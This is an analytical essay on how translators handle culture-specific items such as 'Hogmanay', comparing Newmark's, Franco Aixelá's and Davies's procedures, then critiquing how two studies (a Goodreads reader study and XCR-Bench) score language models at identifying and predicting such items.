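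Lists are easy to teach. A student can learn five headings in an afternoon and will then look more carefully at words for food and festivals. The principle that any word might be an item for some reader is true, but it gives a beginner nowhere to start. *"Realia" e didattica della traduzione* (Rega, 2010) recommends texts full of culture-bound words for first-year students, to show them that translation is a difficult compromise. Lists also make counting possible. A researcher who wants to know how often translators explain or omit items must first decide what to count, and a benchmark needs a fixed set of questions.

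Franco Aixelá himself provides the best support for this reply. He concedes that most items that look culture-specific in one text are nearly always culture-specific, because the difference between two peoples at a given time tends to be stable from text to text. This regularity, he says, lets scholars set up categories in advance. He uses only two broad categories, proper names and everything else. Mendoza García divides scholars into those who count an item as culture-specific only if it causes a translation problem and those who count anything particular to a culture, and places Franco Aixelá in both groups. Pedersen, whose levels depend entirely on the audience, also found topics useful, and *Subtitling Norms for Television* (2011) has a section on the domains his references come from.

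The concession covers two peoples at one time, so it supports a list of culture-specific items only for a stated pair of cultures and a stated date. Such a list can be reliable enough for counting them, but it needs to be checked again before another researcher uses it for different readers. The date can matter even within a decade. Mendoza García thinks cupcakes were still unfamiliar enough in Spain in 2009 to justify replacing them in a translation, but that by 2018 a translator could have kept the word.

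## Ways of handling an item, from keeping it to replacing it

A translator who notices a culture-specific item has to decide how to handle it, and one option is to leave it unchanged. Fernández Guerra illustrates the options by translating "Taste this Christmas pudding" into Spanish in six ways. One version keeps the English name, and another translates it literally as *pudín de Navidad*. The other four replace it with a Christmas sweet made with candied fruit and brandy, a sweet, *turrón* (the nougat that Spaniards eat at Christmas), or simply "this". All six are good Spanish, and each could be the best choice in some text.

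Many scholars have drawn up lists of such procedures, and Newmark's has twelve entries.

### One word through Newmark's procedures

"Hogmanay" is the Scots word for the last day of the year and the party that night. By custom, the first visitor to enter after midnight, ideally a dark-haired man carrying coal or whisky, brings the household luck. Suppose a Scottish woman writes "We spent Hogmanay at my aunt's", and a translator is translating the sentence for readers in Spain, who mark the same night by eating a grape at each of the twelve strokes of midnight.

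The simplest procedure is transference, which moves the word unchanged into the new text, as in *Pasamos Hogmanay en casa de mi tía*. This keeps the name and the Scottishness, but a reader who doesn't know the word can tell only that it is an occasion spent at an aunt's house. Newmark grants that transference gives local colour, but he says it blocks comprehension and that some people wouldn't call it translation. Naturalisation also adapts the word to the pronunciation and word forms of the new language. Dickins repeats Newmark's example *thatchérisme*, the French for "Thatcherism". A Spanish translator could invent *jogmanéi*, which readers could pronounce, but they wouldn't be able to look it up.

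A cultural equivalent would be *Nochevieja*, the Spanish New Year's Eve. Readers would understand it at once and feel something of the occasion, but they would imagine grapes instead of coal. The loss is small here because the date is the same. It is much larger in one of Newmark's examples, which replaces *le cyclisme*, as a national sport of France, with cricket or baseball. That would make no sense in a story about the Tour de France. It also isn't clear which Spanish festival plays the same role as Hogmanay, which was the main winter celebration for many Scottish families before Christmas Day became a public holiday in Scotland in 1958. If the sentence is meant to show that everyone came home, Christmas Eve might be the closer match, but it changes the date and turns the party into a religious feast. Newmark thinks cultural equivalents are inaccurate and best kept for general texts and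 publicity.

Neutralisation replaces the item with words that belong to no particular culture. The translator can describe the thing or give its function. Dickins explains these options as answering "What is it?" or "What does it do?" Newmark describes the samurai as the Japanese aristocracy from the eleventh to the nineteenth century, and gives their function as providing officers and administrators. For Hogmanay, the description could be "the last night of the year" and the function "the party to see in the New Year". Either way the reader understands the visit, but the translation loses the Scottish reference and the name. Losing the name is a problem if the aunt shouts "Happy Hogmanay!" when she opens the door.

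Componential analysis is a more thorough version of this. The translator starts from a component of meaning that both languages share, here "New Year's Eve", and adds the components that set the item apart, such as "Scottish" and "with neighbours calling after midnight". Newmark calls it the most accurate procedure. It is also the longest, and the result would sound unnatural from someone talking about her aunt.

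Literal translation works for "Christmas pudding" but not for "Hogmanay", whose parts mean nothing to modern speakers. Literal translation is a slightly odd entry on this list, since Newmark's main test for a cultural word is that it can't be translated literally. A label is a provisional translation, usually of a new institution's name, that the translator puts in quotation marks until people get used to it. The first Spanish journalist to report on Hogmanay might have written "Scottish New Year's Eve" as a label. Translators should normally use the accepted standard translation if there is one. Franco Aixelá mentions that Spaniards wrote "NATO" before Spain joined the alliance and "OTAN" afterwards. Hogmanay doesn't seem to have an accepted Spanish name other than "Hogmanay".

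Deleting the item gives "We spent the night at my aunt's", which leaves out the reason for the visit. Newmark allows deletion of redundant words in texts that have no special authority.

The other three procedures add something to the item. A classifier is a general noun placed beside it, as in "the festival of Hogmanay". A gloss is an explanation in the text or in a note. A footnote has room to explain the man with the coal, but it interrupts the story. A couplet combines two procedures, as in *Hogmanay, la Nochevieja escocesa* ("Hogmanay, the Scottish New Year's Eve"), which is transference plus a cultural equivalent. For a narrator this is probably the best of the twelve, since it keeps the name and needs only three extra words to give the date and the country. It would sound wrong in dialogue, because a Scottish woman wouldn't explain Hogmanay to her own brother.

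### Semantic and communicative translation

Newmark also distinguished two ways of translating a whole text. Munday (2016), in *Semantic and communicative translation*, quotes his 1981 definitions. In communicative translation, the translator tries to affect readers much as the original affected its own. In semantic translation, the translator tries to convey "the exact contextual meaning of the original", as far as the grammar and vocabulary of the new language allow. The German sign *Bissiger Hund* becomes "dog that bites" in a semantic translation and "Beware of the dog" in a communicative one.

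Munday compares these aims to two of Eugene Nida's, dynamic equivalence (the same effect) and formal equivalence (the same form and content). But Newmark didn't think equivalent effect was always possible. A modern English translator of Homer can't hope to affect her readers the way the poem affected its first Greek listeners.

Newmark lets a translator use neutral words for minor cultural items in a semantic translation, but not cultural equivalents. A semantic translation of a Scottish memoir into Spanish could therefore keep "Hogmanay" or use the Spanish for "the last night of the year", but not *Nochevieja*. A communicative translation could use any of the three.

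In his 1988 textbook, Newmark arranged eight translation methods in a flattened V. One arm emphasizes the source language and runs from word-for-word through literal and faithful to semantic translation. The other emphasizes the target language and runs from adaptation through free and idiomatic to communicative translation. Semantic and communicative translation are next to each other at the bottom, and Newmark thought only these two met the main aims of translation, accuracy and economy.

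Adaptation is at the far end of the second arm because an adapter usually keeps the theme, characters and plot but converts the culture and rewrites the text. A communicative translator can change much of the wording but must still report the same events. A translator who writes *Nochevieja* once is using a cultural equivalent within a translation. If the aunt moves to Seville and her guests eat grapes, the whole text becomes an adaptation. Dickins gives the film example of *The Magnificent Seven*, which moved the story of *The Seven Samurai* from Japan to the American West.

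### Whether the procedures can be ranked

Marco, in *The translation of food-related culture-specific items in the COVALT corpus*, criticises Newmark's list for being redundant and in no particular order. Franco Aixelá did put his eleven procedures in order, according to how much the translator manipulates the item. Conservation keeps the original reference, while substitution replaces it with something closer to the new readers. Most of his examples come from Spanish translations of *The Maltese Falcon*:

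| Group | Procedure | Example (Spanish put back into English) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservation | Repetition | Seattle → Seattle |
| | Orthographic adaptation | Kemidov → Kemidof |
| | Linguistic translation | Inch → *pulgada*, a unit not used in Spain |
| | Explanation outside the text | Arnold Rothstein → the same, with a note that he was a famous gangster |
| | Explanation inside the text | St. Mark → Hotel St. Mark |
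| Substitution | Synonym | Bacardi, at its second mention → the delicious cane liquor |
| | Limited universalisation | An American football → a rugby ball |
| | Absolute universalisation | Corned beef → slices of ham |
| | Naturalisation | Dollar → *duro*, a Spanish coin |
| | Deletion | Dark Cadillac sedan → dark Cadillac |
| | Autonomous creation | Shed tears → shed tears like Magdalens |

In Franco Aixelá's scheme, "naturalisation" means using a cultural equivalent, while Newmark's naturalisation is closer to orthographic adaptation. The shared term can therefore mislead readers who compare the two lists.

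Franco Aixelá knew that changing an item very little doesn't guarantee a similar effect on readers. A word kept unchanged can seem exotic to the new readers even though it was ordinary to the original ones. He also left out some procedures, including attenuation, which replaces something too strong for the new readers with something milder. For example, a translation for American children turned a Spanish mother's slap into a scolding.

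Eirlys Davies, who studied translations of the Harry Potter books in 2003, used seven procedures. Preservation keeps the item, addition keeps it and explains it, and omission drops it. Globalisation replaces it with something more general, and localisation replaces it with something from the target culture. Transformation changes it into something else, and creation introduces an item that isn't in the original. According to Marco, Davies praised Franco Aixelá's work but doubted that anyone could rank procedures by degree of adaptation, so she listed hers without ranking them.

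Scholars' treatment of omission suggests that she was right. Franco Aixelá puts omission beyond the cultural equivalent, near the end of his scale. Marco puts it at the same end because it removes every trace of the source culture. But in Dickins's scheme it comes before the cultural equivalent, just after neutral wording. With the item omitted, "We spent the night at my aunt's" is less Scottish than the original but no more Spanish. So the place of omission depends on whether the scale measures distance from the source culture or closeness to the target culture, and a single line can't show both.

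Dickins built his scheme to compare three earlier ones, by Vladimir Ivir, by Newmark, and by Sándor Hervey and Ian Higgins. He lines up their procedures in seven columns:

1. Words or constructions that aren't part of the target language, such as *mizmar* (an Arab wind instrument) in an English text.
2. Ordinary words in a sense they don't normally have. An Arabic translation of "go up the wall" would be about climbing, not anger.
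3. Foreign words that the target language has already absorbed.
4. Culturally neutral wording.
5. Omission.
6. The expression people would normally use in the same situation. Strangers in China may ask how many people are in your family, where the British would remark on the weather.
7. A counterpart from the target culture where no matching situation exists, as when Romeo and Juliet replace the Arab lovers Qays and Layla.

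Columns 1 to 3 stay close to the source culture. (Dickins's abstract and one passage of his introduction swap the terms "foreignising" and "domesticating", but the rest of the chapter makes clear which end each term refers to.) The names are easy to misread, since Hervey and Higgins call column 6 "communicative translation", a much narrower use of the term than Newmark's. Dickins also found Newmark's "functional equivalent" hard to place, since it could mean a neutral word for what a thing does (column 4) or whatever people would say in that situation (column 6).

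### What decides the choice

The American translator Lawrence Venuti argued that the choice is partly political. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), he contrasted domestication, which makes a foreign text read as if written for its new readers, with foreignization, which lets them notice that it comes from elsewhere. English-language publishers and reviewers prize fluency, so the translator's work becomes invisible. Venuti objected that readers then see a flattering image of their own culture when they should be encountering another culture.

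His case is strongest for translation into English. Franco Aixelá cites his figures for 1984 to 1990, when translations made up 3.5% of the books published in the United States and 2.5% in Britain. In Spain in 1979 they made up a quarter, and half of those came from English. If English readers see so few foreign books, it matters more that those books seem foreign. The argument is harder to apply to translation from English. A Spanish translator who keeps every American brand name isn't resisting a dominant culture, and may be helping it to spread.

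Keeping items is only one part of Venuti's foreignization, which also covers the style of a translation and the choice of what to translate. A translator can keep every street name and still write smooth Spanish. Franco Aixelá, following James Holmes, describes this mixture as typical of modern translations, which modernise the language but leave the setting foreign.

Skopos theory, which Hans Vermeer developed in Germany from the late 1970s, gives a more practical answer. He named it after the Greek word for "aim" and held that the purpose of the translation, which may differ from the original author's, decides how to translate. For example, a tourist brochure for Spaniards should keep "Hogmanay" and explain it, because that word is on the tickets. A comedy reset in Seville should use *Nochevieja*, and a witness statement for a Spanish court should use "the night of 31 December".

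This seems right, and it explains why no procedure is best in general. But a purpose often allows several procedures, as with a novel that should both entertain its readers and show them Scotland. The theory also gives a lot of power to whoever commissions the translation. Vermeer's colleague Christiane Nord tried to limit that power by adding loyalty, the translator's responsibility to the author and the readers as well as to the client.

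Sometimes a translator's choice has little to do with the item itself. Franco Aixelá cites a French series of crime novels whose fixed length forced translators to make cuts, including obscure references. Censorship can also determine the choice. Mohammadpour, Shahnazar and Afrouz (2022), in *Looking through the Lens of Bourdieu*, quote an interview with the Iranian translator Keyhan about Paul Auster's novel *Invisible*. She wrote to tell Auster that the Persian version would leave out explicit descriptions of one relationship, because otherwise the book would not have been published.

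### How scholars made procedures countable

A researcher with a definition of the item and a list of procedures can compare a book with its translation, find each item, label how the translator handled it, and count the labels. Franco Aixelá did this for *The Maltese Falcon*, with 226 proper names and 57 other expressions. He counted each different treatment of an item once, so that the hero's name, Spade, wouldn't dominate the results.

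The 1933 translation, a cheap paperback sold at newsstands, left out 18.8% of the names and dropped or generalised more than 60% of the other expressions. Where the characters eat pickled pigs' feet in the original, they just eat together in this version. The translations of 1969 and 1992 appeared in prestigious literary series, and conserved about 90% of the names and two thirds of the rest. Franco Aixelá attributes this to detective fiction's higher status in Spain by then and to greater familiarity with American culture. He warns that one novel is too little to show a general trend, but the two later translators' figures were within five percentage points of each other, which suggests that shared norms mattered more than personal taste.

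In *The translation of culture-specific items (CSIs) in a non-fiction book*, Giacobbo and Reuillard (2020) applied his labels to *1808*, Laurentino Gomes's popular history of the Portuguese court's flight to Brazil, and its American translation. They highlighted possible items by hand in all 29 chapters and sorted them into sixteen subject categories. They then removed words they decided weren't culture-specific items and chose the cases most useful for analysis from those that remained. When the translator had combined procedures, they usually recorded only the main one.

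The translator used conservation 245 times and substitution 113 times, so conservation made up 68% of the total. When conserving an item, the translator kept the Portuguese word in 122 cases, translated it literally in 69, adapted the spelling in 34 and explained the item in the text in 20. The substitutions included 37 neutral words, such as "Brazilian" for *gaúcho* (someone from Rio Grande do Sul); 36 cultural equivalents, such as "rum" for the cane spirit *cachaça*; and 25 deletions.

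Because of the second filter, the 68% applies to a selection of items, not the whole book. Some labels are also debatable. Giacobbo and Reuillard classify "cities in Pernambuco", for *cidades pernambucanas*, as a substitution by something less specific, though it names the same place and only the grammar has changed. They conclude that the translation is accessible to American readers, partly because Gomes's text often explains the names the translator kept. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers.

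The Iranian study is much larger. Mohammadpour and colleagues took 4,282 sentences containing culture-specific items from *Rebecca*, *Sense and Sensibility* and *The Great Gatsby*, and compared two Persian translations of each novel. They wanted to see whether translators' habits had changed after Iran's Cultural Revolution of 1980, when the government closed the universities for three years and many academics turned to translation for a living. They labelled the translators' choices using a scheme by Liang, who merged the lists of Franco Aixelá, Davies and Göte Klingberg. A second expert checked a quarter of the labelled data and agreed with 96% of it.

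| Procedure | Side | Earlier translations | Later translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transliteration | Foreignising | 1,109 | 1,531 |
| Literal translation | Foreignising | 1,762 | 2,023 |
| Another foreign-sounding word | Foreignising | 57 | 89 |
| Conventional translation | Foreignising | 7 | 8 |
| Explanation outside the text | Domesticating | 98 | 37 |
| Explanation inside the text | Domesticating | 538 | 63 |
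| More general word | Domesticating | 80 | 25 |
| Cultural equivalent | Domesticating | 544 | 495 |
| Omission | Domesticating | 87 | 11 |

Foreignising procedures rose from 68.55% in the earlier translations to 85.26% in the later ones. Mohammadpour and colleagues conclude that Iranian translators foreignised in both periods, and more so after the Cultural Revolution. But they date the "earlier" translations of *Rebecca* and *Sense and Sensibility* to 1992 and 1995. These may be reprint dates, but if the translations were first published then, only *The Great Gatsby* (1965) allows a comparison of before and after. Each version also had only one translator, so the differences could be between translators rather than periods.

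The result depends heavily on how explanations are classified. Liang counts them as domesticating because they help the reader, but Franco Aixelá counts them as conservation because the item is still there. Moving the two rows of explanations to the other side changes the figures to 83.4% and 87.6%, which shrinks the rise from about 17 percentage points to about four. The clearest change is that the later translators explained much less. The difference in classification also means that the 68% for *1808* and the 68.55% for the earlier Persian translations aren't comparable.

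How translators handle an item also depends on what kind of item it is. Marco studied only food-related items, in 36 English books translated into Catalan, and found that neutral wording was the most common solution and domestication the least common. If translators generally keep names and neutralise food, as his results and Franco Aixelá's suggest, then a history book full of Brazilian place names will score high for conservation whoever translates it.

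### What the totals say about skill

Counts are good evidence of translators' habits, and can show that two translators followed similar norms or that one deleted far more than the other. They don't measure skill well, because the labels record how an item was handled and not whether that was a good choice. A translator who copied every difficult word without understanding it would score 100% for conservation.

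Mistakes can also be labelled as procedures. Mohammadpour and colleagues give a menu from *Rebecca* as an example of a foreignising procedure, but in their back-translation the chocolate mousse has become a lettuce dessert with chocolate. Franco Aixelá mentions a Spanish version of another Hammett novel in which "a parson named Hill" becomes "someone called Hill". He thinks the translator probably misread "parson" as "person", although the change looks like a decision to generalise.

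Consistency isn't a reliable sign of a translator's skill. The translator of *1808* called the same uprising the "Tailors' Revolt" in one chapter and the "Tailors' Conspiracy" in another, and Giacobbo and Reuillard reasonably criticise this because readers may not realise that it is one event. But he also explained *quilombos*, the settlements of escaped slaves, at their first mention. Explaining a word once and then using it alone means applying two procedures to one item, and readers of a history book would probably want that.

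## Can models find the items in a text?

A translator must notice an item before choosing a procedure for it. To test whether a model notices the items in a text, researchers need a record of the items it should find, and they have made such records in two ways. One team showed real book reviews to readers from three countries and asked what they couldn't understand. Kabir and colleagues started with a list of American and British items and had language models write a sentence around each one.

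### What readers couldn't follow in book reviews

In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) used English-language Goodreads reviews of books from Ethiopia, India and the United States. They recruited 50 readers online: 8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States.

In a first pilot, Saha and colleagues asked six researchers to mark the culture-specific items that were unfamiliar to them because of their background. The participants found this hard because they had to guess which culture a review came from and then decide what people in their own culture generally know. Saha and colleagues then dropped culture from the question and asked people to mark anything they found difficult or unfamiliar. This felt more natural, but people now marked spelling mistakes and long words too. They also marked different amounts of text for the same difficulty. In one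 review, one reader marked "agricultural shelter", another marked "living in agricultural shelter inland", and a third marked two whole sentences.

The main study kept the broader question and found that 83% of the reviews had at least one culture-specific difficulty. The paper gives this as 50 out of 60 reviews but says elsewhere that there were 57, which would make it 88%. Either figure probably overstates how often readers get stuck, because Saha and colleagues included only reviews in which an older model, GPT-3.5, had already found at least one unfamiliar item. A review also counted as difficult if just one reader marked one cultural phrase.

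In 611 readings, each of one review by one person, readers marked a cultural difficulty 33% of the time and nothing 51% of the time, even though the sample was chosen to contain some cultural difficulties.

Indian and American readers had more trouble with reviews of each other's books than with reviews of their own. Indian readers marked a cultural difficulty in 48% of their readings for American books and 34% for Indian books. For American readers, the figures were 41% for Indian books and 33% for American ones. Indian readers often marked Al Gore's film and Hemingway's "Lost Generation", while American readers marked the Indian film *3 Idiots*. This fits Franco Aixelá's definition, under which an item is specific only relative to a reader. But a third is a high rate for books from one's own country. Americans also marked the American references "Muir woods" and "a classic Heinlein female",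 which could easily puzzle someone who grew up in Ohio without reading science fiction.

The readers rarely marked the same phrases. Saha and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For cultural phrases, alpha was 0.14 among Indians, 0.14 among Mexicans and 0.11 among Americans. For difficult phrases of all kinds, it was between 0 and 0.06. Saha and colleagues take the higher agreement on cultural phrases as a sign that people from one country share some cultural difficulties. That seems right, but 0.14 is still close to chance, so there is no stable list of what "an Indian reader" needs explained.

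### Who decided which difficulties were cultural

The readers marked what they didn't understand but didn't say whether the problem was cultural. According to the paper, GPT-4o made that judgement, using categories that the researchers had developed with ChatGPT and two linguists had reviewed. Two graduate students checked samples of the sorting, and Saha and colleagues put the error rate at roughly 10%. *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, says instead that the human evaluators decided which problems were cultural.

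Some of the published labels look wrong. One reviewer wrote "I myself is a topper from engineering institute". "Topper" is an Indian word for a student at the top of the class, and MBZUAI uses it as an example of a culture-specific item. GPT-4o labeled the phrase non-cultural, but it labeled "Fisssssss...ooouiuu.....!" cultural. The typo "ofost" appears as cultural in one of the paper's tables and as non-cultural in another.

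Saha and colleagues used these labels as the answer key for a test of GPT-4o. They told the model to act as a cultural mediator for a well-educated reader who grew up in a city in India, Mexico or the United States and who liked either fiction or non-fiction. The model had to list every item in a review that this reader might find hard to understand, explain each one in 20 words and rewrite the review. A program then compared the model's phrases with the readers' and counted a match when their meanings were close enough.

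GPT-4o found about 65% of the readers' cultural difficulties (its recall), and about 49% of the phrases it marked matched one of those difficulties (its precision). In a set of reviews with 20 cultural difficulties, a model with these scores would mark about 27 phrases and find 13 of the difficulties.

The scores were similar for all three countries, except that they were lower for American readers of non-fiction. This surprised Saha, since earlier research had found that language models favour Western culture. He told MBZUAI that the models do "equally bad across cultures". The model also adjusted too little to individual readers. Its lists for fiction and non-fiction readers from the same country overlapped more than the real readers' lists did.

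The precision score is probably too low. Across all the reviews, 96 of the model's phrases matched something a reader had found difficult, but only 70 matched a difficulty labelled as cultural. Saha and colleagues say that humans didn't consider the other 26 cultural, but GPT-4o had labelled them non-cultural. These phrases were therefore counted as errors because they conflicted with the model's own earlier labels. "Topper" was one of these supposed errors. Some of the 26, such as "poaching", do look like ordinary vocabulary, so not all of them should count as successes.

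A phrase that no reader marked may also be difficult for other readers, especially since only eight Indians took part. The readers agreed so little that an Indian guessing what other Indians would mark might not do much better than GPT-4o. A human score on the same task would show whether 0.65 is poor or about as good as anyone can do.

### How XCR-Bench got its sentences

Kabir and colleagues avoided disagreement between readers by choosing the items in advance. They drew on two collections of statements about cultures. CANDLE holds 1.1 million statements, including one that people in the USA wear their wedding rings on the left hand. Cultural Atlas uses interviews with community members to describe the customs of many countries. The researchers picked out items by hand, mostly American and British with a few from elsewhere in Europe, and added a description of each from Wikipedia. For each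 item, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write a realistic everyday sentence containing it. Two people chose the most accurate, fluent and realistic of the three sentences.

This is an easy way to get a large, tidy collection, but model-written sentences tend to explain the cultural item. One describes a fish and chips supper by the seaside as "a classic British experience". In another, a woman says "cheers" to a stranger who holds the door, and the sentence adds that this is "a casual British thanks". A British novelist probably wouldn't add either comment, and both make the item easier to spot. The three models that wrote the sentences were also among the eight tested. This may have helped them, particularly when they had to guess a word missing from one of their own sentences, but the published scores don't show whether it did.

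The collection contains 1,098 different items. It has 4.9 thousand parallel sentences according to the paper's abstract, but 4,136 according to the main text. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because a chart of the items by category adds up to 1,034 entries, and adapting each entry once for each of the four target cultures gives exactly 4,136.

The paper is also inconsistent about which of Newmark's categories it covers. Its limitations section places the items mainly in categories 2 and 3 (material culture and social culture) and lists 1, 4 and 5 as missing. The table that maps the categories puts the items in 3 and 4 (social culture, and organisations, customs and ideas). But the limitations section also names the missing areas as ecology, material culture and gestures, which are 1, 2 and 5. The table is therefore probably right, and the numbers in the limitations section look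 like a slip.

Even the table doesn't describe the contents very well. The sentences include a white oak dining table, a plate of fish and chips, and a man crossing his fingers for luck. Newmark would have put the first two under material culture and the third under gestures and habits.

Newmark's categories were too broad for Kabir and colleagues, so they split them into seven with the help of a more recent scheme by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen:

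| Category | Sentences | Example of a labelled item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social tradition | 364 | Hogmanay |
| Social etiquette | 250 | thanked |
| Cultural reference | 171 | Fahrenheit |
| Workplace culture | 133 | business cards |
| Cultural stereotype | 65 | helicopter parents |
| Cultural value | 26 | wild horses |
| Sports tradition | 25 | Little League games |

Some headings match those of the newer scheme only loosely. The newer scheme's heading for what people do with language, such as greeting and requesting, became "workplace culture", and its heading for norms became "cultural stereotype".

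### Whether the labelled items are culture-specific items

The two annotators' kappas, 0.68 for the category and 0.64 for Hall's level, measure how far they agreed on labels for items they already had. They don't measure whether two people would agree on what counts as an item, which is the judgment the identification task requires.

Some of the items meet both definitions. "Hogmanay" has no literal translation, as Newmark required, and most readers outside Britain won't know it, as Franco Aixelá's definition requires. "Thanked" fails Newmark's test because nearly every language has a word for it. Under Franco Aixelá's definition, it would count only if readers of the translation found thanking a stranger for holding an elevator door odd enough to give the translator a problem. Some readers may find it that odd, but the benchmark doesn't identify them.

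"Wild horses" is a better candidate than it looks. The sentence is about a woman who donates to a group that protects them, "seeing them as symbols of America's untamed spirit". Newmark would probably not count the words as cultural, because they are easy to translate. But Franco Aixelá's definition covers differences in connotation, as with T. S. Eliot's April, and wild horses don't suggest freedom and the American West to everybody. In this case, the sentence already tells the reader the connotation, which is the only thing that might have needed explaining.

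"Financial stability" is harder to justify. Kabir and colleagues label both "delaying parenthood" and "financial stability" in the sentence "Couples are delaying parenthood to establish financial stability first". The sentence describes a social trend that happens to exist in America, but a reader in Seoul or Shanghai would understand it easily and might be doing the same thing.

The definition in the models' instructions is broad enough to allow all of these. It covers anything "specific to a particular culture" and anything with "significant cultural meaning", which could be almost any word in a sentence about people.

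The answer key also leaves out some items. Each sentence was written to illustrate a chosen item, and the key labels only that item. One sentence describes "the all-American boy next door with his football scholarship and volunteer work". Only "all-American boy next door" is labelled, but many readers abroad would be more puzzled that a university pays a student to play football. The worked example in the instructions likewise marks "tailgating" but not "football game", although the game is American football.

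The boundaries of the items vary too. In "Hogmanay celebration" the label covers only "Hogmanay", but in "Little League games" it also covers "games". A model can't work out from the definition whether to include the second noun.

### What the two identification scores reward

The boundaries matter because of how the benchmark scores an answer. For each sentence, the exact score is the share of labelled items that the model reproduced word for word. The soft score starts from the similarity in spelling between a labelled item and a marked phrase, calculated from single-character edits as in the Halloween example. A program pairs the labelled items with the marked phrases so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then calculates:

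soft score = 2 × (total similarity of the pairs) ÷ (number of labelled items + number of marked phrases)

Suppose the sentence is "She wears her wedding ring on her left hand" and the only labelled item is "wedding ring". A model that marks just "ring" has left out 8 of the 12 characters, so its soft score is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. Its exact score is 0. Other answers would score as follows:

| What the model marks | Exact score | Soft score |
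| --- | --- | --- |
| "wedding ring" | 1 | 1 |
| "ring" | 0 | 0.33 |
| "her wedding ring" | 0 | 0.75 |
| "wedding ring" and "left hand" | 1 | 0.67 |
| "wedding ring", "left hand" and "wears" | 1 | 0.50 |

The exact score penalizes a harmless extra word inside a phrase but not extra phrases. A model could mark half the sentence and still get a full score, as long as one of its phrases was exactly "wedding ring". The soft score does penalize extra phrases, but it also deducts a third for "left hand", which seems reasonable to mark when the custom is about which hand the ring goes on.

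Comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of how a model behaves. If it never marks more phrases than there are labelled items, its soft score can't be lower than its exact score. These are the results for all eight models, as percentages rounded to one decimal place and ordered by exact identification score:

| Model | Identification, exact | Identification, soft | Prediction, exact | Prediction, soft |
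| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 55.0 | 59.8 | 43.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 78.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 48.7 | 57.2 | 42.9 | 79.0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 48.0 | 60.5 | 46.8 | 81.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9 | 57.7 | 31.9 | 68.3 |

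Llama-3.3 is the only model whose soft identification score is lower than its exact one, so it must have marked too many phrases in at least some sentences. It has the worst soft score but the third-best exact score, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude. DeepSeek-R1 beats Claude by 11 points on the exact score but trails it by half a point on the soft one. I suspect that Claude more often found the right phrase but with slightly different boundaries, or that DeepSeek-R1 marked more phrases, but I can't tell which from the totals.

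Kabir and colleagues write that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 consistently beat the other models on both kinds of score, but Claude ranks seventh of the eight on exact identification.

### Whether prediction is easier than identification

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are much better at predicting a missing item than at identifying one that is present. Their explanation is that prediction resembles a model's training, which probably included many Western items, while identification requires explicit reasoning about which words are culturally specific. The soft scores seem to support their conclusion, ranging from 68 to 82 for prediction and from 49 to 60 for identification.

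The exact scores reverse the order for all eight models. The gap is about one point for Claude, but 18 for Llama-3.3 and 21 for the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

The soft scores can't settle the matter because they measure different things, and the one for prediction gives wrong answers more credit. If the right answer is "Halloween" and a model gives "Christmas", the soft score for identification is 0, because it compares spelling and all nine letters would have to change. The soft score for prediction compares meaning, so the model gets a fair amount of credit for naming another holiday.

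The exact scores aren't a fair comparison either. In identification the answer is somewhere in the sentence, while in prediction the model has to produce one particular phrase out of all those that might fit. The worked example in the prediction instructions leaves out which local place a grandmother goes to every Friday night, "a ritual she has enjoyed for decades". The reference answer is "bingo hall", but "pub" would fit just as well. The reversal therefore shows only that the paper's evidence doesn't establish identification as the harder task, not that identification is easier. Human scores on both tasks would show how much of each gap comes from the scoring.

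As further evidence that identification needs reasoning, Kabir and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in a mode that skips this step. They report that V3.2 did markedly worse on both scores. This is true of the exact score, where V3.2 got 52.29 and R1 got 59.05, but their soft scores were nearly the same, at 59.94 for V3.2 and 60.01 for R1.

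Comparing R1 with V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because V3.2 is a later model that differs from R1 in other ways too. Running V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode would have been a better test. The distilled version of R1, which also reasons before it answers, scored lower than V3.2 on both measures, but it is a much smaller model.

### Results by category and by Hall's level

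The models' scores vary a good deal by category. These are the lowest and highest soft scores among the eight models:

| Category | Identification | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural stereotype | 63–84 | 62–81 |
| Sports tradition | 57–71 | 44–69 |
| Workplace culture | 50–69 | 60–77 |
| Social tradition | 49–64 | 73–86 |
| Cultural value | 46–62 | 65–91 |
| Cultural reference | 52–60 | 72–85 |
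| Social etiquette | 38–49 | 59–82 |

Social etiquette is the hardest category to identify, since even the best model there scores lower than the worst model does on sports or stereotypes. Kabir and colleagues see this as a weakness in the models' cultural reasoning. It may be, but this category also has the least clear labels. It is easy to see where a set phrase like "helicopter parents" begins and ends, but the etiquette items include "thanked" and "someone's weight or appearance", and a careful human might well mark something else in those sentences, or nothing.

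Sports has the lowest prediction scores, probably because the context allows many answers. For example, a family could attend many things every Saturday during baseball season. With only 25 sentences about sports and 26 about values, a few odd sentences can also move the scores for either category by several points.

Kabir and colleagues also report that performance falls steadily from the visible level of culture to the semi-visible to the invisible. This holds for the soft scores in both tasks. But on the exact scores, identification is worst at the semi-visible level, and prediction shows no consistent pattern.

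Each level also mixes very different items. Hall's semi-visible level includes both what the benchmark calls "appropriacy", such as not asking about someone's weight, and workplace norms, such as constructive criticism. Exact identification scores run from 19 to 33 for appropriacy and from 72 to 94 for workplace norms. Most of the appropriacy sentences are etiquette sentences, so the dip at this middle level may just reflect the same etiquette problem. The invisible level includes going to the pub for a pint, under the heading "environment", where the models did well, scoring from 56 to 89.

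The paper names "orientations" as one of the deeper elements that models handle badly. The chart of the collection shows only two sentences under that heading. On the exact measure, five models scored 0 and three scored 100, but two sentences are too few to show much about how models handle deep culture.

### Newer models and related tests

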